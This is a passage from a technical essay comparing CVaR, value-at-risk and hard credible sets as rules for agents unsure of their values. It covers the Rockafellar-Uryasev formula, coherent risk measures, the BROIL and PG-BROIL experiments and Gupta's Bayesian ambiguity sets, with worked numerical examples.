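For weights that obey the constraints, the added terms are zero or negative. The minimum of the whole expression over all q_i ≥ 0 is therefore a lower bound on CVaR. If u_i(a) − t + y_i is negative for some i, the bound is useless, because a large enough q_i makes the expression as low as one likes. Otherwise the last sum is zero at its minimum and the bound is t − (1/α) Σ p_i y_i. The best bound for a given t uses the smallest allowed y_i, which is the amount by which u_i(a) falls short of t, or zero if it doesn't fall short. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the highest of these bounds equals CVaR:

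CVaR of action a = the maximum over t of [t − (1/α) Σ p_i max(0, t − u_i(a))].

The number t works as a target. Its score is t minus 1/α times the expected shortfall of utility below t. As t rises, the first term grows at a rate of 1, and the shortfall penalty grows at a rate equal to the posterior probability that the utility is below t, divided by α. The score therefore stops rising when that probability reaches α, so the utility of the boundary hypothesis k is always a best choice of t. For Bold at α = 0.10, a target of −20 gives −20, a target of 8 gives −4, and a target of 5, its utility under H3, gives the correct value of −2.5.

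Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, introduced the formula for investors, with losses in place of utilities and a minimum in place of the maximum. They proved that an investor can choose the portfolio and the target in a single optimisation, without first finding the boundary of the tail. With a finite list of scenarios, portfolio selection becomes a linear program. They also showed that the portfolio with the best CVaR is the one with the lowest variance when losses are normally distributed, α is at most one half, and the minimum-return requirement binds. Choosing by CVaR therefore differs from choosing by variance mainly when the distribution is lopsided, as it is for Bold.

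### The hypothesis at the boundary

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed that no single level of loss has positive probability. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), covers the other cases, which include every posterior over a finite list of value hypotheses.

The simpler definition, which averages everything at or below a cut-off, gives the wrong value for such posteriors. For Bold at α = 0.10, the cut-off is a utility of 5, where the running total of weight reaches α. Averaging everything at or below 5 counts all of H3 and gives 0, while averaging only what lies strictly below 5 leaves out H3 and gives −20. Counting 0.07 of H3's 0.12 weight gives the correct value, −2.5. *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) describes CVaR in general as a weighted average of VaR, the utility level at the boundary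 of the tail, and the outcomes beyond it. For Bold, the weights are 0.7 on VaR and 0.3 on the outcomes beyond it.

The difference can change the agent's choice. At α = 0.18, the "at or below" average includes all of H2 along with H3 and H4, which gives Bold a score of 5, so the agent picks Bold. CVaR includes only 0.03 of H2's weight, which lowers Bold's score to 1.3 and leads the agent to pick Cautious. The "at or below" average also jumps as α changes. Bold's score goes from −20 to 0 when α passes 0.03, then stays at 0 until α passes 0.15, while its CVaR rises smoothly over the same range.

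Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR (expected shortfall with the sign reversed) is always continuous in α. They also show that the simpler average can penalise hedging, which is a more serious defect. Suppose hypotheses A, B and C have weights 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. One action is worth −20 under A and 10 under B and C, and another is worth −20 under B and 10 under A and C. Choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected utility of −5 under A and B, and 10 under C.

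At α = 0.06, the simpler average gives each of the two actions 8.5, because neither disaster alone is probable enough to fill the 6% tail and the average then includes every other hypothesis. It gives the coin toss −5, so an agent that follows it would choose either action over the coin toss, which spreads the risk. CVaR also gives the coin toss −5 but gives each action −15, which reverses the preference. CVaR rewards hedging whatever the shape of the posterior because it counts the boundary hypothesis only partially.

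### Vetoes and capped influence

Because the adversary chooses new weights for each action, a hypothesis can affect one action's score and not another's. At α = 0.10, H4 gets 30% of the weight in Bold's score but none in Mixed's, although it is the second-worst hypothesis for Mixed. A hard set, by contrast, has the same members for every action.

A hypothesis has a *veto* if no action can score above the utility u_i(a) that the hypothesis assigns it, whatever the others imply. Under CVaR, a hypothesis has a veto exactly when its weight p_i is at least α, because its cap p_i/α is then at least 1 and the adversary can put all the weight on it. At α = 0.10, H1, H2 and H3 each have a veto and H4 does not. H4 gains one when α falls to 0.03. Because the weights sum to 1, at most 1/α hypotheses can have a veto at once. A hard set gives every member a veto, however small its weight, and gives hypotheses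 outside the set no influence.

If a hypothesis has less weight than α, the other hypotheses always supply part of the score, and good enough prospects under them can raise the score above u_i(a). Suppose H4's utility for some action falls by d and nothing else changes. Under any permitted weights, the average falls by q_4 × d, which is at most (p_4/α) × d. The minimum therefore falls by at most (p_4/α) × d, a bound proportional to H4's weight. At α = 0.10, each point by which H4 lowers its valuation of Bold lowers Bold's score by at most 0.3 points. The cap limits H4's share of the score but not the size of d.

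At α = 1, the caps equal the posterior weights. Since the new weights must also sum to one, they must equal the posterior weights, and CVaR is the posterior mean. As α falls, the caps rise and the adversary keeps every option it had before, so an action's score cannot rise. Once α is no larger than the smallest posterior weight, the adversary can put all the weight on any one hypothesis, and CVaR is the minimum over all hypotheses with positive weight. In the example, Bold's score falls to 2 at α = 0.20, and Cautious beats Bold at any smaller α.

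### Splitting and sampling

Splitting H1 into 30 copies doesn't change an action's CVaR. Each copy has one thirtieth of H1's weight and so one thirtieth of its cap, which means the copies' caps add up to H1's cap. The adversary can spread any weight it could have put on H1 over the copies, and the average utility stays the same because each copy assigns the action the same utility as H1. The same argument applies to a hypothesis with a veto. If someone splits H3 into 12 copies, no single copy has a veto at α = 0.10, but the adversary can still put all its weight on the 12 copies together.

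This indifference depends on the partial count at the boundary. Acerbi and Tasche compare CVaR with the worst conditional expectation, in which the adversary must select whole hypotheses. It can pick any group with a combined weight above α, and the action's score is its average utility over that group. For Bold at α = 0.10, the worst group is H3 and H4 together, which gives 0. If H3 is split into 12 copies of weight 0.01, the adversary can combine H4 with just eight of them, and the score falls to about −1.8. With 1,200 copies it is about −2.5. Acerbi and Tasche show that expected shortfall, which is another name for CVaR, is the largest value this measure of risk can take as the underlying space of possibilities varies. CVaR therefore already gives the adversary the flexibility that dividing hypotheses more finely would otherwise create.

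CVaR also behaves better than a sampled minimum, which becomes more cautious as the sample grows. With CVaR, α sets the level of caution, and more samples only make the estimate more accurate. Acerbi and Tasche prove that the average of the worst fraction α of n independent samples converges to the true CVaR with probability 1 as n grows. At α = 0.25, Bold's estimated CVaR settles at 3.2, while its sampled minimum settles at −20.

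Small samples remain a problem for both rules, because CVaR cannot respond to a hypothesis that is absent from the sample either.

### CVaR as a worst case over a fixed set

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) divides methods for handling uncertainty into two groups. Robust methods take the worst case over a set of plausible scenarios, regardless of each scenario's probability. Risk-sensitive methods assign probabilities and apply a risk measure to the resulting distribution. The hard-set rule resembles a robust method, while CVaR fits both descriptions because of a theorem about risk measures.

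Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have, and called measures with all four *coherent*. For scores of actions, where higher is better, the properties are these:

- **Monotonicity.** If one action is at least as good as another under every hypothesis, its score is at least as high.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding a constant to an action's utility under every hypothesis adds the same constant to its score.
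- **Positive homogeneity.** Multiplying an action's utilities by a positive number multiplies its score by that number, so a common change of scale leaves the choice between actions as it was.
- **Superadditivity.** Adding two actions' utilities, hypothesis by hypothesis, gives a score at least as high as the sum of their separate scores.

The last two together imply that a coin toss between two actions never scores below the average of their scores. The simpler tail average violates this in the example with A, B and C.

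Because of translation invariance, a score can be read as how far an action is from being acceptable. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, define the risk of a financial position as the amount of money its holder would have to add to make it acceptable. If an action is acceptable when it scores at least zero, Bold needs another 2.5 units of utility under every hypothesis to become acceptable at α = 0.10.

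For a finite list of hypotheses, the representation theorem is that a score is coherent if and only if there is a fixed set Q of probability distributions over the hypotheses such that

score(a) = the minimum of Σ q_i u_i(a) over all q in Q.

It is easy to check that a minimum of averages has all four properties. For the converse, let Q be the set of all distributions under which every possible list of utilities averages at least its score. A standard separation argument then shows that each action's score equals its average utility under some distribution in Q. In their abstract, Artzner and colleagues describe this result as the universality of scenario-based methods.

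Both rules are coherent, so each takes the worst expected value over a fixed set Q of distributions. For CVaR, Q contains every distribution with q_i ≤ p_i/α. For the hard-set rule, Q contains every distribution that puts all its weight on members of S, because the worst such distribution puts everything on the worst member. CVaR's set therefore has a sharp boundary too, and the hard and soft rules differ in what Q contains. The hard set's Q allows certainty in any member of S but no weight on hypotheses outside S. CVaR's Q only limits how far each weight can rise above the posterior.

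CVaR's Q always includes the posterior, so a CVaR score never exceeds the posterior mean. The hard-set rule's Q excludes the posterior whenever S omits a hypothesis with positive weight, and the rule's score can then exceed the mean. If H4 gave Bold −200 instead of −20, Bold's posterior mean would be 2.6, but its hard-set score, the minimum over H1 to H3, would still be 5.

The worst conditional expectation is coherent but not indifferent to splitting, so coherence alone does not guarantee that indifference. Coherence does guarantee that both CVaR and a hard set reward hedging and avoid dominated scores. It does not determine which distributions an agent should guard against, so it cannot settle the choice between the two rules.

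### Planning with CVaR

Brown and colleagues turned the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula into a planning method called BROIL, after the initials of their paper's title. A robot's plan, or *policy*, specifies how likely it is to take each action in each state. BROIL represents a policy by the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. These numbers must satisfy linear constraints that balance the flow into and out of each state. The policy's total reward under any one reward function is also linear in these numbers.

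Let ψ_i be the policy's performance under reward function i. BROIL chooses the policy, the target t and the shortfalls y_i together, to maximise

λ Σ p_i ψ_i + (1 − λ)[t − (1/α) Σ p_i y_i],

subject to y_i ≥ t − ψ_i, y_i ≥ 0 and the traffic constraints. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. The researchers report that problems with thousands of states took a few hundred seconds on a laptop. Optimising a policy for VaR instead is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

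The parameter λ mixes the posterior mean with CVaR. Brown and colleagues added it because a robot that optimizes only for the tail may behave absurdly. A self-driving car, for example, might never merge onto a busy motorway. The mixture is also a worst case over reweightings, in which each hypothesis's weight must stay between λp_i and [λ + (1 − λ)/α]p_i. Any λ above zero removes every veto, because the other hypotheses always keep some weight. In the four-hypothesis example at α = 0.10, the mixture picks Bold once λ exceeds 0.43.

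A robot that can randomise also faces a version of Demski's mixture objection. By the minimax theorem, a policy that maximises CVaR is among the best policies for some single mixture of the reward functions, with the adversary's weights in place of the posterior's. For instance, Cautious is the best action for the mixture with 0.3 on H4 and 0.7 on H3. Maximising CVaR therefore still optimises a mixture, but one that depends on which actions are available to the robot. If a new action looked excellent under the old mixture and terrible under a neglected hypothesis, the adversary would shift weight to that hypothesis, up to its cap, whereas the posterior mean would keep the same weights.

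BROIL has two versions of ψ_i. The return version uses the policy's total reward under function i. The baseline-regret version subtracts the total reward that the demonstrator would have earned under the same function, so the goal is a policy that never does much worse than the demonstrator. Subtracting this baseline is one way to choose a zero for each hypothesis, and it changed the robot's route in one of the experiments.

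In the first experiment, a factory's machines age through four stages, and at each stage the agent can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing usually costs little but can cause expensive damage, which becomes more likely as a machine ages. Brown and colleagues sampled 2,000 reward functions from a prior distribution over the costs and set α to 0.01, so each policy's CVaR was its average over its worst 20 samples. The policy that maximised the mean never replaced anything. The policy that maximised CVaR always replaced parts at the last stage and sometimes did so at the two middle stages. Intermediate values of λ produced policies with a much better CVaR and only slightly lower expected return than the policy that maximised the mean.

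In the second experiment, a robot watched one demonstration in a grid of white and red cells with an exit in a corner. The demonstrator walked only on white cells and did not show what to do in the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. The robot could infer that white was probably better than red, but not by how much. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set α to 0.05, so the tail contained 100 samples.

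The policy for the posterior mean took the short cut through red, and the return version with λ = 0 also entered red, but only at the far-right cell. Some of the sampled reward functions under which the return version did worst penalized white cells heavily and red cells only slightly more, so a long detour over white was also risky. The regret version with λ = 0 avoided red entirely. When white cells carry a large penalty, the demonstrator also incurs it by walking on them, so subtracting the demonstrator's return removes much of that penalty. The worst cases are then mainly the reward functions that penalize red heavily, because the demonstrator never stepped on red. Both versions used the same posterior and the same α, so the choice of baseline alone determined whether the robot entered unfamiliar terrain.

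Brown and colleagues compared these policies with two earlier methods. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for risk and is designed to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell. LPAL, a method by Syed and colleagues, takes a worst case over reward functions and penalises the largest deviation from the demonstrated visits. The LPAL policy avoided the red cells but moved so randomly that it didn't always leave quickly. The regret version of BROIL had better expected performance and better CVaR than either method.

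BROIL had a built-in advantage here because it maximises those two quantities directly, and the researchers measured them on the same posterior it used for planning. No policy could have done better than the best trade-offs it found. The experiment shows what the trade-offs look like, but not how the policies would perform if the posterior were wrong.

LPAL is also a poor substitute for a hard credible set. Its adversary may choose reward functions without regard to their posterior weights, so no coverage level determines which functions it considers. The comparison therefore tests CVaR against a worst case that ignores the posterior, and does not show how CVaR compares with a minimum over credible hypotheses. Part of that test could use BROIL's program. With λ = 0 and α at or below 1/2,000, the program maximises the minimum over all the samples, which is the form of the hard-set rule that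 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for whole routes.

### From linear programs to learned behaviour

A linear program needs a list of states and a known model of how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. The agent tries out its current policy, scores the same trial runs under every sampled reward function, and finds the target t by checking each resulting score. It then adjusts the policy to make better actions more likely, giving reward functions in the tail a weight of [λ + (1 − λ)/α]p_i and the others λp_i. Scoring a run under many reward functions takes computing time but no further trials.

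The update counts the boundary hypothesis in full. This makes little difference when there are many samples with small weights, but in the four-hypothesis example at α = 0.10 and λ = 0, it would give H3 a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.7 in the update for Bold. Javed and colleagues describe their gradient as approximate.

The first tests of the method used known priors over rewards. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal and could cut through a grey region of uncertain value. Crossing had an expected value of +5 but a 5% chance of being worth −500. At any α up to 0.05, the CVaR of crossing would depend only on the −500 hypothesis. With λ close to 1 the robot drove straight through, at λ = 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low λ it took a longer path that almost entirely avoided it. A simulated arm likewise entered a risky area less often as λ fell.

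The tests with demonstrations are more informative about value uncertainty, because the agent had to infer its reward functions from a few human comparisons between demonstrations. In *TrashBot*, three comparisons were meant to teach a robot to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border. In *Reacher*, a robot arm learned to reach a target from five comparisons, which gave no evidence about an uncertain region that later lay in its way. The table gives average results for PG-BROIL and three alternatives. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrated actions, preference-based learning optimises the single best-fitting reward function, and Bayesian REX optimises the mean of the same kind of posterior PG-BROIL uses.

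| Method | TrashBot: rubbish collected | TrashBot: steps in grey border | Reacher: steps in uncertain region | Reacher: steps at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Preference-based learning | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Bayesian REX | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The comparison with Bayesian REX best isolates the effect of pessimism. In Reacher, the posterior included reward functions that assigned the unseen region rewards anywhere from −1 to +1, and their mean happened to be positive. The agent that maximised the mean therefore entered the region often, while PG-BROIL mostly stayed out and still spent slightly more time at the target. But the results varied widely between episodes and came from only three training runs per method, so the small difference in time at the target means little.

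Pessimism had a different benefit in TrashBot, where it made the robot more active by reducing the value of a feature on which the hypotheses differed. That feature was white floor, which appeared in most of the good demonstrations. The posterior mean rewarded standing on it about as much as picking up rubbish. But many reward functions in the posterior gave it a negative value, so a robot that also had to do well under those couldn't score highly by staying put. Collecting rubbish was the safer way to do well across the hypotheses.

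In the video game *Boxing*, PG-BROIL finished 23.9 points ahead of its opponent on average, and none of the five other methods that Javed and colleagues tested had an average lead above 1.7 points. The reward functions assigned values to hitting the opponent, being hit and keeping away. The posterior mean put a high weight on hitting and too little on the danger of staying close, whereas PG-BROIL's policy landed hits and avoided being hit.

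The researchers reported the best value of λ, which was 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing. An agent with no access to the true reward could not select λ this way, so the results show what the mixture can achieve with a well-chosen setting. Much of the TrashBot result also comes from the mean, which had 80% of the weight in the objective. None of the five alternatives took a minimum over posterior hypotheses, so these experiments, like BROIL's, do not compare CVaR with a hard credible set.

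Training was sometimes unstable when λ was close to zero. In the navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0 did worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR, even though λ = 0 optimises CVaR alone. Javed and colleagues suspect this happens because reward functions enter and leave the tail abruptly during training. They also tried the entropic risk measure, a smooth alternative to CVaR, and got similar results.

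## What each rule guarantees, and how cautious it is

In the four-hypothesis example, Bold scores 5 by the minimum over H1 to H3 and −2.5 by CVaR at α = 0.10. Both are lower bounds on how good Bold is, but they bound different quantities and hold under different conditions.

### Two lower bounds

If the true hypothesis is in S, then

true utility of action a ≥ the minimum of u_i(a) over all i in S, for every action a at once.

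If the true hypothesis is in S, no action is worse than its score, because the score is the action's minimum utility over the hypotheses in S. So if S has posterior probability β, the agent can say with probability β that every action is at least as good as its score. This holds however many actions there are and however someone chooses among them. Even a saboteur who knew the true utility function and looked for the action whose score most overstated its value would find none that broke the bound. If the true hypothesis is outside S, an action can be worse than its score. Bold, for example, scores 5 but is worth −20 if H4 is true.

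CVaR bounds an expected utility. For every action at once,

Σ q_i u_i(a) ≥ CVaR of action a, for every belief q with q_i ≤ p_i/α,

which follows from the adversary's version of the definition. The belief q could belong to a second engineer who started from a different prior, or to the agent itself after it corrects a mistake in its weights. At α = 0.10, someone who thinks H4 ten times as probable as the agent does, and so gives it 30%, still expects at least −2.5 from Bold. The bound also holds after news that the truth lies in a particular group of hypotheses, if the group's weight is at least α, because such news multiplies the weights of its members by at most 1/α. Learning that either H3 or H4 is true lowers Bold's expected utility to 0, which is still above −2.5.

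The cap allows certainty in a single hypothesis only if that hypothesis has a weight of at least α. CVaR therefore guarantees nothing about an action's utility under the true hypothesis unless the agent gives that hypothesis at least this much weight. If the list of hypotheses is long, there may be none with this much weight, and if the posterior is continuous, there are none.

Neither guarantee implies the other. A hard set S protects the agent if one of its members is true, however small that member's weight. But if S contains 95% of the posterior and α = 0.05, CVaR's density cap is 20, which is enough to raise the probability of the values outside S from 5% to 100%. CVaR's guarantee therefore extends to people who are certain that the truth lies outside S.

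### VaR as an upper limit on both

Value-at-risk (VaR), the highest utility level that an action reaches with posterior probability at least 1 − α, is also a minimum over a set, but the set may differ from action to action:

For each set S with posterior probability at least 1 − α, consider the minimum of u_i(a) over S. The value-at-risk (VaR) of action a is the highest of these minimums.

To see this, let m be the action's lowest utility in any such set. The action's utility is at least m under every hypothesis in the set, and therefore with probability at least 1 − α, so its VaR is at least m. The set of all hypotheses under which the action's utility is at least its VaR also has probability at least 1 − α, and the action's lowest utility in that set is its VaR.

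In the example at α = 0.12, a set needs 88% of the posterior. It can leave out H3 or H4, but not both.

| | Cautious | Mixed | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum without H4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Minimum without H3 | 2 | 0 | −20 |
| VaR at α = 0.12 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| CVaR at α = 0.12 | 2 | −1 | −1.25 |

VaR leaves out H4 when it scores Bold and H3 when it scores Mixed. A fixed set leaves out the same hypotheses for both actions, so no fixed set with 88% of the posterior can score an action above its VaR. CVaR can't either, since it averages over the worst α of the posterior, where the action's utility never exceeds its VaR. Whether CVaR or a fixed set is more cautious depends on the set and the action. For Bold, CVaR is lower than the minimum without H4 but much higher than the minimum without H3.

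Statisticians have found the same equivalence for prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes that contain the real one with a stated probability. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows that the worst case over any such set is a level of VaR the agent can achieve, and that the right set gives the best VaR possible. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the optimal policy for an agent that maximises VaR is always a worst case over a suitably designed set. This is an odd sense of "optimal" for an agent that is unsure of its values, since the agent may drop H4 from the set precisely because the action it is about to take is wrong under H4.

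*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) points out that a set of this kind also appears when an agent maximises CVaR. It consists of the hypotheses under which the chosen action reaches the target t in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. But once t is fixed, the best action minimises expected shortfall below t, which depends only on hypotheses outside the set, whereas a worst-case rule over the same set would consider only those inside. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) similarly concludes that agents minimising expected loss have to account for the probability left outside the set whenever losses there could be larger, which matters most when losses are highly asymmetric.

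### Why VaR is hard to optimise

In the earlier example with hypotheses A, B and C, each of two actions was disastrous under a different hypothesis of weight 0.05. At α = 0.06, each action has a VaR of 10, but a coin toss between them has a VaR of −5. A compromise between two good plans can therefore be bad. VaR may have many local maxima across the space of plans, and a method that improves a plan in small steps can stop at one that isn't the best. The problem is combinatorial because choosing a plan also means choosing which hypotheses to ignore. With 2,000 equally weighted samples and α = 0.05, there are about 10^171 ways to choose the 100 to ignore.

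Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, also point out that the probability of reaching a given level can be hard to compute even for a single plan. If the unknown quantities are uniformly distributed over a box, the acceptable plans form a convex set (for failure probabilities below one half), but no efficient algorithm can compute the probability accurately unless P = NP. They note that convexity and easy computation rarely occur together. The simplest case with both is the normal distribution.

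One way round the problem is to draw N hypotheses from the posterior and require the plan to reach the level under all of them. This is the sampled minimum again, now with a guarantee. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a result by Calafiore and Campi for plans with n adjustable quantities, counting the level itself as one. If utility is concave in these quantities under every hypothesis, then, under mild further conditions, the chosen plan reaches its level with posterior probability at least 1 − α, except with probability δ over the draw of samples, when

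N ≥ (2n/α) ln(12/α) + (2/α) ln(2/δ) + 2n.

With n = 200 and both α and δ at 0.01, this requires 285,063 samples. The guarantee covers only the chosen plan and doesn't ensure that the sample contains the true hypothesis.

CVaR is a substitute that takes less computation. Let s be the level the agent wants to reach. The probability of falling short of s is the posterior average of a step function, which is 1 when u_i(a) is below s and 0 otherwise. The step function makes the problem nonconvex, so Nemirovski and Shapiro replace it with a convex function ψ of the shortfall z = s − u_i(a). They require ψ to be non-negative and non-decreasing, to equal 1 at z = 0, and to exceed 1 for any positive shortfall. The posterior average of ψ is then at least the probability of falling short.

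The lower ψ is, the tighter the bound. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so ψ(z) is at least 1 + cz, where c is its slope at zero, and it is also at least 0. The lowest possible choice is therefore a ramp, max(0, 1 + z/t), with t = 1/c. The agent can choose any t > 0, and requires

Σ p_i max(0, 1 + (s − u_i(a))/t) ≤ α.

If we multiply by t and take s + t as the target, this becomes the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, and the requirement becomes that the action's CVaR is at least s. CVaR is thus the tightest bound an agent can get by replacing the step function with a convex function and averaging.

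Later papers sometimes drop that qualification. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes CVaR as the tightest convex upper bound on VaR. The paper works with losses; for values, the equivalent is the tightest concave lower bound. This is false as a claim about all such bounds. The minimum over H1, H2 and H3 is also concave, because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in the probabilities of a mixed plan. It never exceeds VaR at α = 0.12, and it gives Bold a value of 5, whereas CVaR gives −1.25.

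### Linear utilities and a normal posterior

The rules' caution is easiest to compare when utility is linear in unknown weights. Suppose each action has d features, such as the time it takes and the metres of grass and lava it crosses, and its utility is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight. Let the posterior over the weight vector w be normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. An action with feature vector x then has a normally distributed utility, with mean μ·x and standard deviation

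σ = √(xᵀΣx).

When utility is normally distributed, each rule scores the action by subtracting a multiple of σ from the mean. At the 5% level, VaR is the 5% quantile of the utility, which is 1.645σ below the mean. CVaR is the average utility below that quantile, which is 2.063σ below the mean (the standard normal density at 1.645, 0.103, divided by 0.05).

The natural hard set is the *credible ellipsoid*, which contains every w with

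(w − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − μ) ≤ r²,

where r is just large enough for the ellipsoid to hold 95% of the posterior. If one rescales the weights so that they are independent with unit variance, the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius r, and the action becomes a direction. The worst point of the ball lies r units back along that direction, so the rule subtracts rσ. To find r, note that the squared distance from the centre is now the sum of d squared standard normal variables. It therefore has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and r² is the 95% quantile of that distribution.

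| | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of σ for VaR | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| Multiple of σ for CVaR | 2.063 | 2.063 | 2.063 | 2.063 |
| Multiple of σ for the 95% ellipsoid | 1.96 | 2.45 | 4.28 | 11.15 |
| Chance that a given action is worse than its ellipsoid score | 2.5% | 0.7% | 0.001% | almost 0 |
| Share of the posterior in the ellipsoid that reproduces CVaR | 96% | 88% | 6.5% | almost 0 |

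With one unknown weight, CVaR is slightly more cautious than the credible set. With two or more, the credible set is more cautious, and the gap grows with the number of weights. VaR and CVaR depend only on the distribution of the action's utility, which is a single number however many weights determine it. The credible ellipsoid has to contain the whole weight vector. With d weights, the squared distance from the centre averages d, so a typical vector is about √d away, and the ellipsoid must reach about that far to contain 95% of them. A vector of ten weights is nearly always far from average in some direction, but rarely in a direction chosen beforehand.

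This can change the agent's choice even when the extra weights are irrelevant to it. Suppose a default action is worth 0.5 under every hypothesis, and an alternative has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 that comes from two unknown weights. The alternative scores 0.94 by CVaR and 0.55 by the ellipsoid over those two weights, so the agent chooses it under either rule. If the engineer adds eight weights that affect neither action and takes a 95% ellipsoid over all ten, the alternative's ellipsoid score falls to −1.28 and the agent chooses the default. The engineer could restrict only the two relevant weights and leave the other eight free, but then the score of an action that depended on those eight would have no lower bound.

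CVaR would need an α of about 0.000025 to be as cautious as the ellipsoid in ten dimensions. Few posteriors are reliable that far into the tail. Stanford's *Chance Constrained Optimization*, a set of lecture slides, calls even a 0.999 confidence level "meaningless" unless one is sure about the tails of the distribution.

### The region that reproduces CVaR

The last row of the table gives the ellipsoid whose worst case is exactly the CVaR at α = 0.05 for every action. It has radius 2.063 and, in ten dimensions, contains only about 6.5% of the posterior, so it very probably excludes the truth.

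The explanation is that this ellipsoid is a set of averages. When utility is linear, an action's expected utility under a belief q equals its utility at q's average weight vector:

Σ q_i (w_i · x) = (Σ q_i w_i) · x.

CVaR is therefore the minimum of m·x over the means m of all permitted reweightings of the posterior. Statisticians call the set of these means a *zonoid region*. At α = 1 it contains only the posterior mean. It grows as α falls, and for a finite list of hypotheses it eventually equals their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all.

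The averages need not be hypotheses the agent considers possible. Suppose the penalty for crossing lava is 0 with probability 0.97 and 100 with probability 0.03. At α = 0.10, the adversary can raise the probability of 100 to 0.3, so the zonoid region runs from 0 to 30. The agent acts as if the penalty were 30, although it is certain that the penalty is not 30. The share of the posterior inside a zonoid region is therefore a poor guide to how well CVaR protects any particular action. Researchers in robust optimisation have also started from sets and related them to CVaR. *From CVaR to Uncertainty Set* connects several commonly used sets with bounds on CVaR.

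### The smallest set that is safe for each action

In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gupta works out how small a fixed set can be if it only has to protect each action separately. His decision-maker doesn't know the probabilities of future demand or returns but has a posterior over them. Gupta requires that any decision that meets a constraint throughout the set also meets it under the true probabilities, with posterior probability at least 1 − ε. For linear utilities, this means that an action's worst-case utility over the set must never exceed its VaR. The set doesn't have to contain the truth with any particular probability.

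A smallest convex set with this property exists only if VaR is concave, which it usually isn't. As data accumulate, the posterior of most well-behaved models approaches a normal distribution. VaR then approaches the mean minus a fixed multiple of σ, and the smallest set approaches an ellipsoid whose radius is that multiple, 1.645 at ε = 0.05. Gupta calls this set asymptotically optimal and compares other sets with it.

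He proves that every credible region is wider than the optimal set in at least one direction, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the dimension. At ε = 0.05, the factor is 1.70 in three dimensions, 2.60 in ten and 3.41 in twenty. It is smaller at stricter levels, such as 2.18 in twenty dimensions at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.05, CVaR's region is 1.25 times as wide as the optimal set in any dimension.

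With finite data, the asymptotically optimal set generally doesn't meet the guarantee, so Gupta constructs slightly larger sets that do. One of them needs only the posterior mean and covariance. It subtracts √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations, or 4.36 at ε = 0.05, which is slightly more than the credible ellipsoid subtracts in ten dimensions. It subtracts less than the ellipsoid only in higher dimensions or at larger ε. For unknown probabilities over a finite list of outcomes, he finds a tighter set, based on relative entropy, for which the number of standard deviations subtracted approaches 2.45.

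These savings depend on how utility varies with the unknown weights. Gupta's sets work for linear utilities and some curved ones, but he gives a quadratic case in which any safe set must be about as large as a credible region. An assistant that adjusts ten settings to a person's estimated preferences could face something similar. Suppose its utility is minus the squared distance between the estimated and true preferences, measured in posterior standard deviations. The minimum over a ball of radius 1.645 is −2.7, but the true utility is below that with probability 99%. The minimum over the 95% credible ball is −18.3, which is exactly the VaR. CVaR is −21.3 when the assistant computes it from the utilities themselves, so it still works here, but replacing it with a worst case over average weights does not.

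Gupta tested his sets on portfolios of twelve industry indices. The investor sought the highest expected return subject to a limit on the CVaR of losses, and used a set with a 90% guarantee to guard against errors in the estimated probabilities. Gupta compared his sets with confidence regions, which are the non-Bayesian counterpart of credible regions and are about the same size as them.

In simulations with a known true distribution and a limit of 3%, the investor who took past frequencies as exact exceeded the limit about half the time, even with very large samples. Confidence regions kept the risk well below the limit, but with around 250 observations they sometimes led the investor to buy nothing. Gupta's sets kept the risk within the limit at least 90% of the time and earned returns fairly close to those of the investor with no protection. Portfolios based on Gupta's sets also avoided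 shrinking to zero with 300 observations and about 100 possible outcomes, as the confidence-region portfolios did.

He then used actual returns from March 1998 to December 2014, with a limit of 6%. Each month the investor treated the previous 36 months' returns as the only possible outcomes, which was almost certainly wrong.

| Method | Average monthly return (%) | CVaR of losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
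| Gupta's set from mean and covariance | 0.40 | 4.93 |
| Gupta's set from relative entropy | 0.41 | 5.95 |
| Confidence region, chi-squared form | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Confidence region, relative-entropy form | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Past frequencies taken as exact | 0.52 | 8.72 |
| Equal shares in every industry | 0.59 | 7.94 |
| Minimum variance | 0.77 | 10.85 |

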